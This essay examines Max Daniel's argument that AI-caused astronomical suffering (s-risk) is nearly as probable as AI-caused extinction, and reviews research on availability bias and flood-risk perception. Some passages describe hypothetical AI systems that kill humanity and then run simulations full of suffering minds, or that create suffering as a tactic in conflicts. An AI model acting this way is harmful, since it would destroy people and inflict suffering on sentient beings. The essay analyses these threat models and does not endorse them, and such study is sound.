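# How probable AI-caused astronomical suffering is compared with AI-caused extinction, and how intuition misjudges unprecedented events

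## The claim and the argument behind it

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is the risk of an event that causes severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. An extinction risk is the risk that all humans die. An existential risk is the risk of either extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, for instance under a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Artificial intelligence could pose all three risks, because AI systems far more capable than people might pursue goals that their makers did not intend. Most attention has gone to the chance that such systems would kill everyone.

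In 2017 Max Daniel, of the Foundational Research Institute (later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk), gave a talk on s-risks in Boston to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In the written version, Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Daniel argues that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI, and that they seem absurd partly because nobody can recall an example of one.

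### Scope and severity

Daniel built the concept on a scheme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which charts risks by scope and severity. Scope is the number of individuals at risk, from one person, through a region and everyone alive, up to almost all future generations. Severity is how badly each of them is harmed, from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing". A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is as severe as the crash but larger in scope. Existential risks are in the corner of the chart where the harm is crushing and affects almost all future generations. Just beyond that corner, Bostrom added two labels in brackets, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity. He notes in an endnote that on some theories of value a state of being can be much worse than death,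 but he doesn't explore the idea.

Daniel puts s-risks in that bracketed space, though the fit is loose. Bostrom's cosmic scope meant destroying the reachable universe's capacity to produce minds, whereas Daniel means a universe that produces a great many minds that suffer. Daniel uses factory farming as the standard for severity, which requires less suffering per victim than the word "hellish" suggests. Many people think the life of a hen in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring the hen into existence, and an s-risk involves lives roughly that bad in vastly larger numbers.

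*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) excludes factory farming because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. The Center for Reducing Suffering nevertheless treats factory farming as structurally similar to some s-risks, which makes it a partial precedent that shares their mechanism on a smaller scale.

Baumann also sorts s-risks by cause. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of an agent pursuing another goal. An agential s-risk is one that an agent causes intentionally, as an end or as a means. A natural s-risk is astronomical suffering that no agent causes, for example if wild animals were suffering on a great many planets. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying, and they matter little to a comparison with AI-caused extinction because, by definition, no AI system causes them.

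### Daniel's argument

Daniel addressed probability because a simpler argument for preventing s-risks fails. Its premises are that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks and that s-risks are by definition the worst risks, and it concludes that the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. But "worst" covers only scope and severity, and a risk deserves no effort if its probability is zero or if nobody can do anything about it. Daniel therefore needed to argue that s-risks are likely enough to bother with, and used extinction from AI as the benchmark because part of the audience already took it seriously. The case has five premises.

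1. The reaction "this is absurd" rests on the lack of any remembered example.
2. Reactions of that kind systematically underrate events without precedent.
3. Artificial sentience and superintelligent AI are both plausible, and people have reasons to expect them that have nothing to do with s-risks.
4. Suffering on a vast scale does not require evil intent.
5. Worry about s-risks therefore assumes nothing beyond what people who worry about AI already accept.

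Daniel concludes that AI-related s-risks are not much less likely than AI-caused extinction. Daniel also argues that, at the very least, anyone who worries about AI-caused extinction but not about s-risks bears the burden of proof.

The first two premises address the gut reaction that there is no reason to worry about suffering across the universe when we cannot even send humans to Mars. Daniel admits to having reacted in much the same way at first. But people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, and an unprecedented event has no past examples to recall. In *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, the transcript of the talk, Daniel calls the resulting error the "absurdity heuristic". If the psychology is right, it removes one bad reason for calling s-risks improbable.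 A hunch with a poor basis can still be correct, though, so the positive case for the conclusion has to come from the other premises.

Artificial sentience, the less familiar of the two technologies, is the capacity of a machine or simulated mind to have experiences, including suffering. Daniel concedes that philosophers disagree about it, but holds that it is possible in principle under most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind. Researchers had already drawn up a roadmap with concrete milestones for one version, the emulation of a whole human brain on a computer. When someone in the audience asked why anyone should care about an emulated brain, Daniel replied with a well-known thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that do the same job, until the whole brain is hardware. It doesn't seem right to say at any step that the person has just stopped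 mattering.

Daniel says less about superintelligent AI, which the audience knew well, and mostly points to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In his argument, the victims are sentient programs, which could exist in very large numbers because software is easy to copy. Superintelligence would let the suffering spread much further, above all by making it possible to settle space. Neither technology alone would obviously be enough to cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

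The premise about intent answers a stronger objection than absurdity. A universe full of suffering is a very specific outcome, and specific outcomes seldom come about unless somebody aims at them. If hardly anyone would aim at this one, it should be extremely unlikely. Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose final goal is suffering, but replies that suffering can also come about by accident or through conflict. People might fail to notice the distress of sentient programs they create, because the programs cannot communicate. An AI with a goal unrelated to suffering (the stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips) might run simulations that contain suffering minds because the results are useful. Agents who compete for the same resources may also do terrible things to one another although none of them values the suffering, which Daniel says is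 true of most wars.

Daniel illustrates the last route with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician named Matt has to make Greta, a copy of a human mind, run her owner's household. When Greta refuses, Matt speeds up her subjective time so that a few seconds for him are months of solitary confinement for her. He wants her compliance and has no interest in her pain as such. Although Matt has no evil intent, the suffering is not incidental, because he inflicts it deliberately as a means. On Baumann's typology, a cosmic version of the story would therefore be an agential s-risk. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) classifies conflicts between AI systems in the same way, because an AI might create suffering as a tactic even if none of the parties wants suffering for its own sake.

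The argument depends mostly on its final premise, which Daniel stated in two ways. The written version says that concern about s-risks requires no new technology and no "qualitatively new feature" beyond what the AI risk community already considers. In the spoken version, Daniel says that "only few additional assumptions" are needed. The difference affects how probable s-risks are. If they required no further assumptions, someone who accepted the usual AI scenario would have no obvious point at which to reject the argument. Each additional assumption provides one, and unless it is certain to hold, it makes that path to an s-risk less likely than the scenario it started from. A few assumptions that each had an even chance of holding would weaken the conclusion only a little, but if each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the conclusion would fail, at least for that path.

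Daniel also expected the argument to remind listeners of Pascal's wager, which holds that hell is so bad that one should take precautions against it however unlikely it is. His main point about probability in the written version is that the argument for s-risks starts from current science and general knowledge of the world and spreads probability over the ways the future might go, rather than multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous harm. He says only that such reasoning could "in principle" justify the view that the probability is not negligibly small, which is a good deal weaker than the claim that s-risks are about as likely as extinction. For example, a probability of one in a thousand is not negligible when the stakes are cosmic, but it is a hundred times smaller than one in ten.

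Daniel is also inconsistent about what s-risks are being compared with. The written version starts with AI-related extinction risk, draws its conclusion about "AI-related x-risks" (existential risks), and returns to extinction in the summary. Daniel introduces s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, so they can't be more probable than existential risks as a whole, though they could be more probable than extinction alone. People usually discuss the comparison with extinction, which is also the fairer test of whether s-risks have received too little attention.

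The claim is also comparative, so someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of killing everyone could accept it and conclude that both risks are tiny. The burden of proof falls only on people who already fear extinction but dismiss astronomical suffering.

### What counts as an s-risk

The probability of an s-risk depends heavily on how the term is defined, and at least three definitions are in use. Daniel's original definition, severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far", sets a fixed threshold. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, still defines s-risks in nearly the same words, and adds that a future with many fortunate lives generally counts too if it also contains vast severe suffering.

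*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". An amount is significant in this sense if it is large compared with all the suffering one should expect in the future. The threshold therefore rises with expected suffering, which is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. DiGiovanni explains that the average includes only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control, so torment in an unreachable galaxy would not raise the threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk now prints the paper's definition at the top of Daniel's talk and keeps the older one in the body.

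In a third usage, s-risks are outcomes worse than human extinction. *S-risks*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that people who talk about s-risks often mean this.

A single imagined future shows how the three differ. Althaus and Gloor describe a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, in which some event then creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. Suppose the unhappy lives are as bad as a battery hen's.

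This easily qualifies as an s-risk by Daniel's original definition. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion in 2020. Fifty years at that rate would come to 3.5 trillion animals, and 10²⁵ is nearly three trillion times as many. Someone who counts every insect that ever lived may want a larger figure than 10²⁵, and the example works just as well with one. The 10³⁵ happy lives make no difference, because the definition does not involve weighing happiness against suffering.

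Althaus and Gloor also call their example an s-risk, but by their definition, whether it qualifies depends on how much suffering one expects overall. If the average over possible futures is 10²⁴ lives of this kind, the event adds ten times the expected amount and clearly qualifies. But if someone sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a far worse future with 10³² miserable lives, that possibility alone raises the average to 10²⁹. The same event then adds only a ten-thousandth of the expected amount, which is hard to call significant.

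A moving threshold is useful to people whose main aim is to reduce suffering, because it reserves the term for events that would be worth their effort. A fixed threshold would also include outcomes that are enormous by the standards of Earth's history but trivial beside other possible outcomes. However, a moving threshold makes it harder to compare probabilities, because one has to estimate how likely the various terrible futures are before knowing which of them count.

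The mostly happy future is probably not an s-risk under the third usage, but that depends on one's values. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Someone who thinks a thousand happy lives make up for one miserable life will much prefer this future to extinction, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering will prefer the empty universe and call the same future an s-risk.

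Whether every s-risk is an existential risk also depends on one's values. The written version of Daniel's talk gives the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks this universe fulfills humanity's potential would consider it an s-risk but not an existential risk, because no potential is lost. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* therefore lists it as a common mistake to treat s-risks either as entirely distinct from existential risks or as a subset of them.

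### Comparing two outcomes that can both happen

AI could cause both extinction and astronomical suffering. An AI system that kills humanity may go on to create suffering minds for its own purposes, and 80,000 Hours notes that the necessary technological progress could continue after humans are gone. In the talk, Daniel calls this "only a small further step" from the familiar story in which the paperclip machine takes the Earth apart for raw material. Astronomical suffering could also occur while humans survive, whether or not they remain in control.

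The natural measure for Daniel's claim is the probability ratio: the probability of an AI-related s-risk divided by the probability of AI-caused extinction. (The probability of an s-risk means the probability that the outcome actually comes about.) Write S for AI-related suffering on that scale and E for the death of all humans through AI. Because S can happen with or without E, the ratio splits into two parts:

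ratio = P(S given E) + P(S without E) ÷ P(E)

The first part of the ratio is the chance that an AI which has killed everyone goes on to cause astronomical suffering. The second part comes from futures in which AI does not wipe out humanity, and it grows as extinction becomes less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of astronomical suffering is 5% if AI kills everyone and 1% if it does not. With a 10% probability of extinction, the ratio is 0.05 + 0.09, or 0.14. With a 1% probability, it is 0.05 + 0.99, or 1.04. Two people who agree on the chance of suffering in both cases can therefore differ more than sevenfold on the ratio, only because one of them thinks extinction is less likely.

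The choice of definition can change the ratio of s-risk probability to extinction probability even more. Suppose extinction has a probability of 10%, and AI has a 20% chance of building the mostly happy future with its 10²⁵ miserable lives and a 1% chance of building one in which misery predominates. The ratio is 2.1 if both futures count as s-risks, but 0.1 if only the second does, which is the one nearly everyone would call worse than extinction. Daniel's claim would be true under the broader definition and doubtful under the narrower one. 80,000 Hours also says the likelihood depends largely on the definition, and its guess that s-risks are much less likely than extinction covers only outcomes worse than extinction.

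The two probabilities also have to be compared over the same unlimited time frame, as the chances that AI ever causes each outcome. AI could cause extinction within decades, while suffering on a cosmic scale might take thousands of years of expansion through space to build up. A forecast that stops at 2100 would therefore include extinction but miss most of the suffering.

Daniel never gives a figure for "much more unlikely". If the chance that AI kills everyone is again 10%, a ratio of one half puts the s-risk at 5%, which few people would call much less probable. A ratio of one thousandth puts it at 0.01%, which makes Daniel's claim plainly false, though someone who cares a great deal about suffering might still want to work on the problem. A ratio of around one tenth, which puts the s-risk at 1%, is harder to judge. A tenfold difference is "much less likely" in ordinary speech, but careful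 people's estimates of a single risk in this field can differ by more than that, so the difference may be too small to detect.

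## How remembered examples shape probability judgments

Daniel's argument relies on psychological research that began in the early 1970s, when Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often answer a hard question about probability by answering an easier one. The easier question may be how readily examples come to mind, or how closely the case resembles a typical one. Daniel uses both questions to explain why s-risks seem absurd, but the two don't always shift a judgment in the same direction.

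### From a question to an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, illustrate the availability heuristic with a person who has no statistics on divorce in a community and estimates the rate by recalling divorces among people they know. The more divorces the person recalls, or the more easily they come to mind, the higher the estimate.

People can evidently sense how many examples they could think of without finishing the search, or even starting it. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants seven seconds to guess how many items they could produce in two minutes. The items were either members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, or words made from nine given letters. The guesses closely tracked the numbers participants produced, with correlations of .93 for the categories and .96 for the words.

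The shortcut usually works, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words with three or more letters. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask". For each letter, most participants chose first place, and the median estimate was that the letter appears there twice as often as in third place. Of the 152 participants, 105 chose first place for most of the letters and 47 chose third place. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference.

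Textbooks often repeat this result, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* (Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1998) found only one published replication, a one-page article. It also discusses an objection from the psychologists Lopes and Oden that the five consonants in the experiment were unusual, because 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in first place. Someone who knew only that consonants tend to come first could reasonably answer "first" for K without trying to recall any words.

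Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in German, comparing first place with second. To work out what the availability heuristic predicts, they had some students write down as many words as they could in ten seconds and timed others as they came up with a single word. For every letter, students thought of words with the letter in first place at least as readily as words with it in second. If people relied on availability, they should therefore have favored first place for nearly every letter. Instead, their judgments mostly followed the true proportions, which ranged from about 10% in first place for C to 99% for G. They mainly erred by overestimating low proportions and underestimating high ones. Although the German study did not repeat the original exactly, its results mean that the letter experiment gives only weak support to a general theory of memory and probability.

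A lesser-known experiment from the 1973 paper is better evidence, because Tversky and Kahneman measured recall as well as judgment. They played recordings of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex whose names were more famous.

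### Judging causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to real risks. They made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death in the United States, ranging from smallpox, which had killed nobody there since 1949, to heart disease. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as unusually well-informed citizens, which cause in each pair was more common and by how much.

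The students generally identified the more common cause of death when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke, and on average they thought accidental deaths were 25 times as common. Most also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

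In another experiment, 74 different students estimated how many people die from each cause per year. The researchers gave each student one true figure as a guide, either 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 from electrocution. The table shows the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers) for some of the causes.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, students given the vehicle figure | Estimate, students given the electrocution figure |
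|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year in the group given the vehicle figure and at roughly 250 in the other group.

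Frequency doesn't explain all of the errors. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but students thought tornadoes killed five to seven times as many. Estimates for botulism, floods, homicide and cancer, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe as sensational, were too high compared with those for other causes of similar frequency. Estimates for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes and stroke, which they call "undramatic, quiet killers", were too low.

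People can still underestimate a vivid risk in absolute terms. Students guessed less than half the true number of homicides, though this was much closer than their guess for diabetes deaths, which was about a twentieth of the true number or less. So if one of two AI risks is more vivid, that distorts how people compare them, but it doesn't follow that people overestimate the more vivid one.

Newspaper coverage may help explain these errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of their local paper and counted 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide killed more people. The paper reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The number of deaths reported from each cause correlated only weakly with the true death rate (.33), but more strongly with the students' errors once the researchers had allowed for frequency (.59 and .56 in the two groups).

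Two members of the team, Combs and Slovic, followed this up in 1979 with a study of two newspapers. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) reports that selective coverage in these papers correlated with errors in people's judgments at .85 and .89. According to a passage from the study quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. The passage also says that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but the ratio is about 92 with the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used.

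The imbalance in coverage has lasted. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news*, which covers several major American publishers from 1999 to 2020, reports one mention of heart disease for every 323 deaths from it, and about a hundred times as much coverage per death for homicide. Our World in Data made a similar comparison for 2023. According to FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News still gave homicide and drug overdoses far more coverage than was proportional to their death tolls, and gave cancer and heart disease less.

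This evidence fits the availability heuristic, because people who read about many murders and few cases of diabetes in the news will find murders easier to recall. But it doesn't prove that newspapers cause the errors. Editors may print what readers already find gripping, and coverage would then match people's misjudgments even if nobody learned anything about risk from the news.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help much. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that people overestimate causes of death that are easy to imagine, easy to remember or heavily publicized, and asked them not to let this influence their answers. Over 31 pairs, they did no better than students who weren't warned. In a second attempt, the researchers showed students earlier participants' wrong answers and asked them to improve on them. Students who were also told about the bias moved closer to the truth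 53.8% of the time, against 52.4% for those who weren't. Daniel says people underestimate unprecedented events "if we aren't careful", but remembering that the bias exists may not be enough to prevent this.

Results about rare causes of death can't settle how people judge s-risks, so they don't clearly count against Daniel. People who overestimate the risk of botulism, which killed about two Americans a year, won't necessarily overestimate the risk of something that has never happened. Every cause on the list had killed people at some time. Even smallpox, for which the average guesses were 88 and 37 deaths a year, had a long and terrible history. People can therefore remember a few examples of a rare event, some of them perhaps striking, but they have no examples of an unprecedented one. The results may not even show a bias toward overestimating rare events.

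### Bias or regression toward the mean

Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that availability might explain why people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. If people recall about as many deaths from a rare cause as from a common one, their estimates for the two will be too similar.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested the assumption about recall by asking 40 people in Germany to count the deaths they could remember among family, friends and acquaintances from each cause on the American list. Participants generally recalled more deaths from causes with higher actual death rates in Germany (rank correlation of .77), so the assumption behind the proposed explanation is doubtful.

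Hertwig and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, regression toward the mean. When two sets of numbers are imperfectly related, cases at the extreme of one set tend to be closer to the average in the other. If people sometimes mix up causes of death at random, they can only mistake the rarest cause for a more common one and the most common cause for a rarer one. Average estimates will then be too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common, even though nobody is biased toward exaggerating rare dangers.

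If the pattern comes from random error, it should reverse when researchers sort the causes by people's estimates instead of by the true death rates. Hertwig and colleagues tested this with the estimates of 45 participants in Germany. People seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones when the researchers sorted by true rate, but the same answers seemed to show the opposite when they sorted by estimate. A tendency to inflate rare risks can't easily explain both results.

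They also calculated how often people would choose the wrong cause from a pair if random scatter in individual estimates were the only source of error. Across the 106 pairs, the predicted and actual shares of wrong answers had a correlation of .84. For 77% of the pairs, the predicted share was higher than the actual share.

Random error may not fully explain the pattern, because the two ways of sorting the data did not give perfect mirror images. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may avoid very large numbers, or may move uncertain guesses toward the average, which is a sensible way to reduce error when they know little. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already considered the idea that people avoid extreme numbers and thought it implausible, because students who compared the frequencies of English words did not underestimate large ratios.

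The gap between tornadoes and lightning is much harder to explain as noise. Random errors by different people should largely cancel out, but the students and the League members made nearly the same errors on particular pairs. After the researchers adjusted for the general trend, the two groups' remaining errors correlated at .90. Something the groups shared, such as the same news or the same way of remembering it, must have influenced them. The study's evidence for availability therefore comes mainly from errors about particular causes, and hardly at all from the general overestimation of rare causes.

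### How many examples, or how easily they come

The original account of availability left unclear whether people who judge by memory rely on how many examples they recall or on how easy recalling them feels. The two usually agree.

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz and colleagues (1991) separated the effect of how easily people recall examples from the effect of how many they recall. They asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Most people can think of six examples without much trouble but struggle to think of twelve. Among those who described six, the people with assertive examples rated themselves as more assertive than the people with unassertive ones. Among those who described twelve, the people with assertive examples rated themselves as less assertive, although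 they had produced twice as much evidence of assertiveness. They apparently took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

The effect has held up on average. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined more than 250 studies that compared short lists with long ones. They found a medium-sized effect, but also signs that selective publication had exaggerated it. The feeling of ease accounted for only roughly a third to a half of the effect.

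For judgments of risk, the number of examples people recall may matter more than the ease of recalling them. Hertwig and colleagues compared several models of how people decide which of two diseases or causes of death is more common. One model used the number of cases people could recall from their own social circle. Another used ease, which the researchers estimated from how often German newspapers mentioned each disease or cause of death. Over 736 comparisons, the recall model's predictions of the share of people choosing each answer were off by about 20 percentage points on a standard measure of error, and the ease model's by about 27. The ease model did well for types of cancer, however. Newspaper counts are also an indirect measure of the feeling of difficulty that Schwarz and colleagues produced directly, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

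A third model, in which people keep a rough running tally of how often things happen and don't need to retrieve examples, did almost as well as recall. Hertwig and colleagues conclude that people probably switch between methods, for instance using a general sense of frequency when they can't recall a case among their acquaintances. This complicates Daniel's premise that intuitive estimates depend on recall, because even for ordinary causes of death, where the true answers are known, researchers can't easily tell whether people are recalling examples or doing something else.

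When people look only for real instances of an event that has never happened, the number of examples and the ease of recalling them give the same result, because there are none to recall. The two can differ when people accept something merely similar. The *Black Mirror* story about Greta is only one example, but anyone who has seen it can recall it at once. Asking a skeptic to list ten ways AI might cause astronomical suffering could also make it seem less likely to them, because they may get stuck after four and take the difficulty as a sign that it is improbable.

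### Judging by resemblance

People can also judge probability without any record of past events. When they use the representativeness heuristic, they ask how closely a case resembles a typical member of a class or a typical product of a process. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Steve, "a meek and tidy soul" with a passion for detail, and judge whether he is more likely to be a farmer, a salesman, an airline pilot, a librarian or a physician. They rank the occupations by probability in the same order as they rank them by how well Steve fits the stereotype. They judge him likely to be a librarian because he fits that stereotype, even though there may be far more farmers than librarians.

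Most people likewise think a coin is more likely to land heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads than three heads followed by three tails, although each exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 64. They make this mistake because the mixed sequence looks more random, not because they remember seeing more sequences like it. Yudkowsky stresses that people don't consciously decide to judge by similarity; one outcome just feels more likely to them.

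Tversky and Kahneman (1974) write in *Judgement under uncertainty* that people usually rely on the availability heuristic when they judge how frequent something is or how plausible a development is. People usually rely on the representativeness heuristic when they judge whether a thing belongs to a class or comes from a particular process.

An experiment in the 1973 paper led people to use different heuristics on mathematically identical problems. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 students a diagram with six rows, each containing five Xs and one O. A path through the diagram takes one symbol from each row. About 40% of paths contain five Xs and one O, while about 33% contain six Xs. But it is easier to trace a path made entirely of Xs, and 54 students thought there were more of these paths. Only 13 correctly favored paths with one O.

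The researchers then gave 82 people the problem as a card game. Six players each draw a card from a deck in which five-sixths of the cards carry an X and the rest an O. Of the 82 people, 71 correctly judged that five Xs and one O would come up more often than six Xs. Five Xs and one O match the proportions of the deck, so that outcome seems typical. The card game drew attention to these proportions, whereas the diagram had drawn attention to individual paths, and most people shown the diagram had given the opposite answer.

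In the version of the talk on the Center on Long-Term Risk website, Daniel says that intuitive estimates often depend on "how easily we can recall a prototypical example" of an event. This wording combines the availability heuristic, in which people judge probability by ease of recall, with the representativeness heuristic, in which they judge it by comparison with a prototype.

Real judgments may involve both recall and resemblance, so combining them isn't necessarily a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician remembers earlier patients who did, since those cases are the most memorable, and asks whether this patient is like them. If not, the clinician may conclude that suicide is unlikely. This can go badly wrong, because the patient may be unlike anyone the clinician has treated.

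Still, the two heuristics can lead to different errors about unprecedented events. Both make such an event seem unlikely if it resembles nothing familiar. But if it closely matches a familiar story, the resemblance may make it seem quite likely, even though people can recall no real instance of it. Daniel's conclusion that people systematically underestimate the probability of unprecedented events therefore holds only for events that don't resemble something familiar.

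Tversky and Kahneman speculated that when people regard an event as so unusual that the past is no guide, they often make up a story leading from the present to the event. The event seems probable if they find one compelling story, and impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable one. Tversky and Kahneman did not test this idea in the paper.

AI-caused extinction and AI-caused astronomical suffering are both unprecedented, but both resemble familiar ideas. Many films depict machines turning on humanity, and the torment of vast numbers of minds is similar to hell.

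Resemblance to a familiar story does not always make an event seem more likely, because the effect depends on the kind of story. Someone who notices that an s-risk sounds like hell may group it with religious threats they don't believe in, while someone reminded of *Black Mirror* may class it as science fiction. The s-risk would then seem absurd because of a resemblance they noticed, not because they failed to recall an example. Daniel offers no evidence about which of these explains the reaction, and they call for different replies. Pointing out that unprecedented things sometimes happen answers someone who is looking for a past example, but someone who thinks s-risks sound like a story about hell needs to hear how the mechanism would work.

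## Why people underrate events they have never experienced

People who dismiss a danger because they can't recall an example of it are often wrong. The clearest evidence comes from studies of people who live beside rivers, because hydrologists can estimate how often a river will reach a given height, and researchers can compare those estimates with what residents expect.

### Floods larger than anyone remembers

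In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates completed a dissertation on LaFollette, a Tennessee town that had flooded badly in 1950. Most of the residents and business owners he interviewed thought the 1950 flood was one of a series, but Turner and Travis (2021) write in *Robert W. Kates* that the interviewees could barely imagine a flood much larger than the ones they had recently experienced. Kates attributed this to an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred" and called people on flood plains "very much prisoners of their experience". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) quote both remarks in *Facts vs. Fears* and interpret them as examples of the availability heuristic.

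People judge how bad the next flood could be by recalling earlier ones, so they prepare for nothing worse than the worst they remember. But that flood is a poor guide to the worst that can happen. Suppose the climate is stable and each year's highest water level is independent of the year before. If someone has lived by a river for ten years, there is an even chance that the next ten will bring a higher flood than any they have seen, because the highest of the twenty yearly peaks is equally likely to fall in any of the twenty years. After thirty years by the river, the chance is also even for the next thirty.

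Even people who had lived through a flood gradually stopped preparing for another. Several business owners told Kates's interviewers that they had stocked up on sandbags right after the flood, later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and were no longer sure where the bags were. *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author*, in which Travis retells this story, adds that experts also struggled with floods larger than any on record. One engineering calculation for the local creek made the 1,000-year flood one and a half times as large as another source's "maximum probable flood". Kates complained that experts often stated such guesses as fact. The larger guess may have been too high, so a lack of precedent does not always lead to underestimates, at least among people who do calculations.

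Protection against small floods can make residents less prepared for large ones. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 book by Kates and his fellow geographers Ian Burton and Gilbert White, who found that dams and levees make floods less frequent but apparently give people a false sense of security. People then build more on the flood plain, and each flood that gets through causes far more damage. Suppose a town has a flood every five years that costs $1 million, or $200,000 a year on average. A levee then stops all but one flood every fifty years, but that flood costs $20 million because the flood plain is now full of houses. The average cost has doubled to $400,000 a year, although nearly everyone in town has seen fewer floods than their parents did.

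Flood losses in the United States followed this pattern. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, the country had spent more than $10 billion on flood control since 1936, yet average annual losses kept rising. Pennsylvania had about 66 dams in 1972, when flooding from Tropical Storm Agnes did more than $3 billion of damage there. However, rising losses are only indirect evidence of what people believe. A levee does make riverside land safer in most years, and a family that understands the danger might still build there if they expect the government to pay for repairs.

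### Why homeowners didn't buy insurance

The federal government introduced subsidized flood insurance in 1968, but by mid-1972 fewer than 275,000 homeowners had bought it. Rapid City, South Dakota, had 29 policies in force when a disastrous flood hit in June 1972, and Pennsylvanians had bought only 683 before Hurricane Agnes. For *Limited Knowledge and Insurance Protection* (1977), the economist Howard Kunreuther worked with Ginsberg and other colleagues to interview 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,066 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Half of them had insurance.

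Most of the homeowners expected no federal aid after a disaster, including most of those who expected large losses. Price doesn't fully explain the lack of insurance either. Among uninsured people who named the most they would pay, 27% in the flood areas and 34% in the earthquake areas named more than the actual premium. More than 60% of the uninsured didn't know they were eligible for a policy, and many expected no damage from a severe flood or earthquake.

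Past experience did more than anything else to make homeowners take the hazard seriously, particularly in areas that flooded. People who had lived in an area longer were more likely to see the hazard as serious along rivers, but less likely to on the coast and in earthquake country. One explanation is that rivers flood often enough for long-term residents to have seen a flood, while long-term residents on the coast or near a fault have mostly lived through years without a disaster.

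Some people's estimates were probably too high, though. Uninsured homeowners gave lower probabilities of flooding than insured ones, as Daniel's premise would suggest. But insured and uninsured homeowners gave similar probabilities of a severe earthquake, and many in both groups expected one to cause more than $10,000 of damage, which was probably too much for California's wood-frame houses. Some people evidently went without earthquake insurance even though they expected a severe earthquake to be very costly. Homeowners were also strongly influenced by people they knew. Those who considered the hazard serious and knew somebody with a policy were 55 percentage points more likely to have one than those for whom neither was true.

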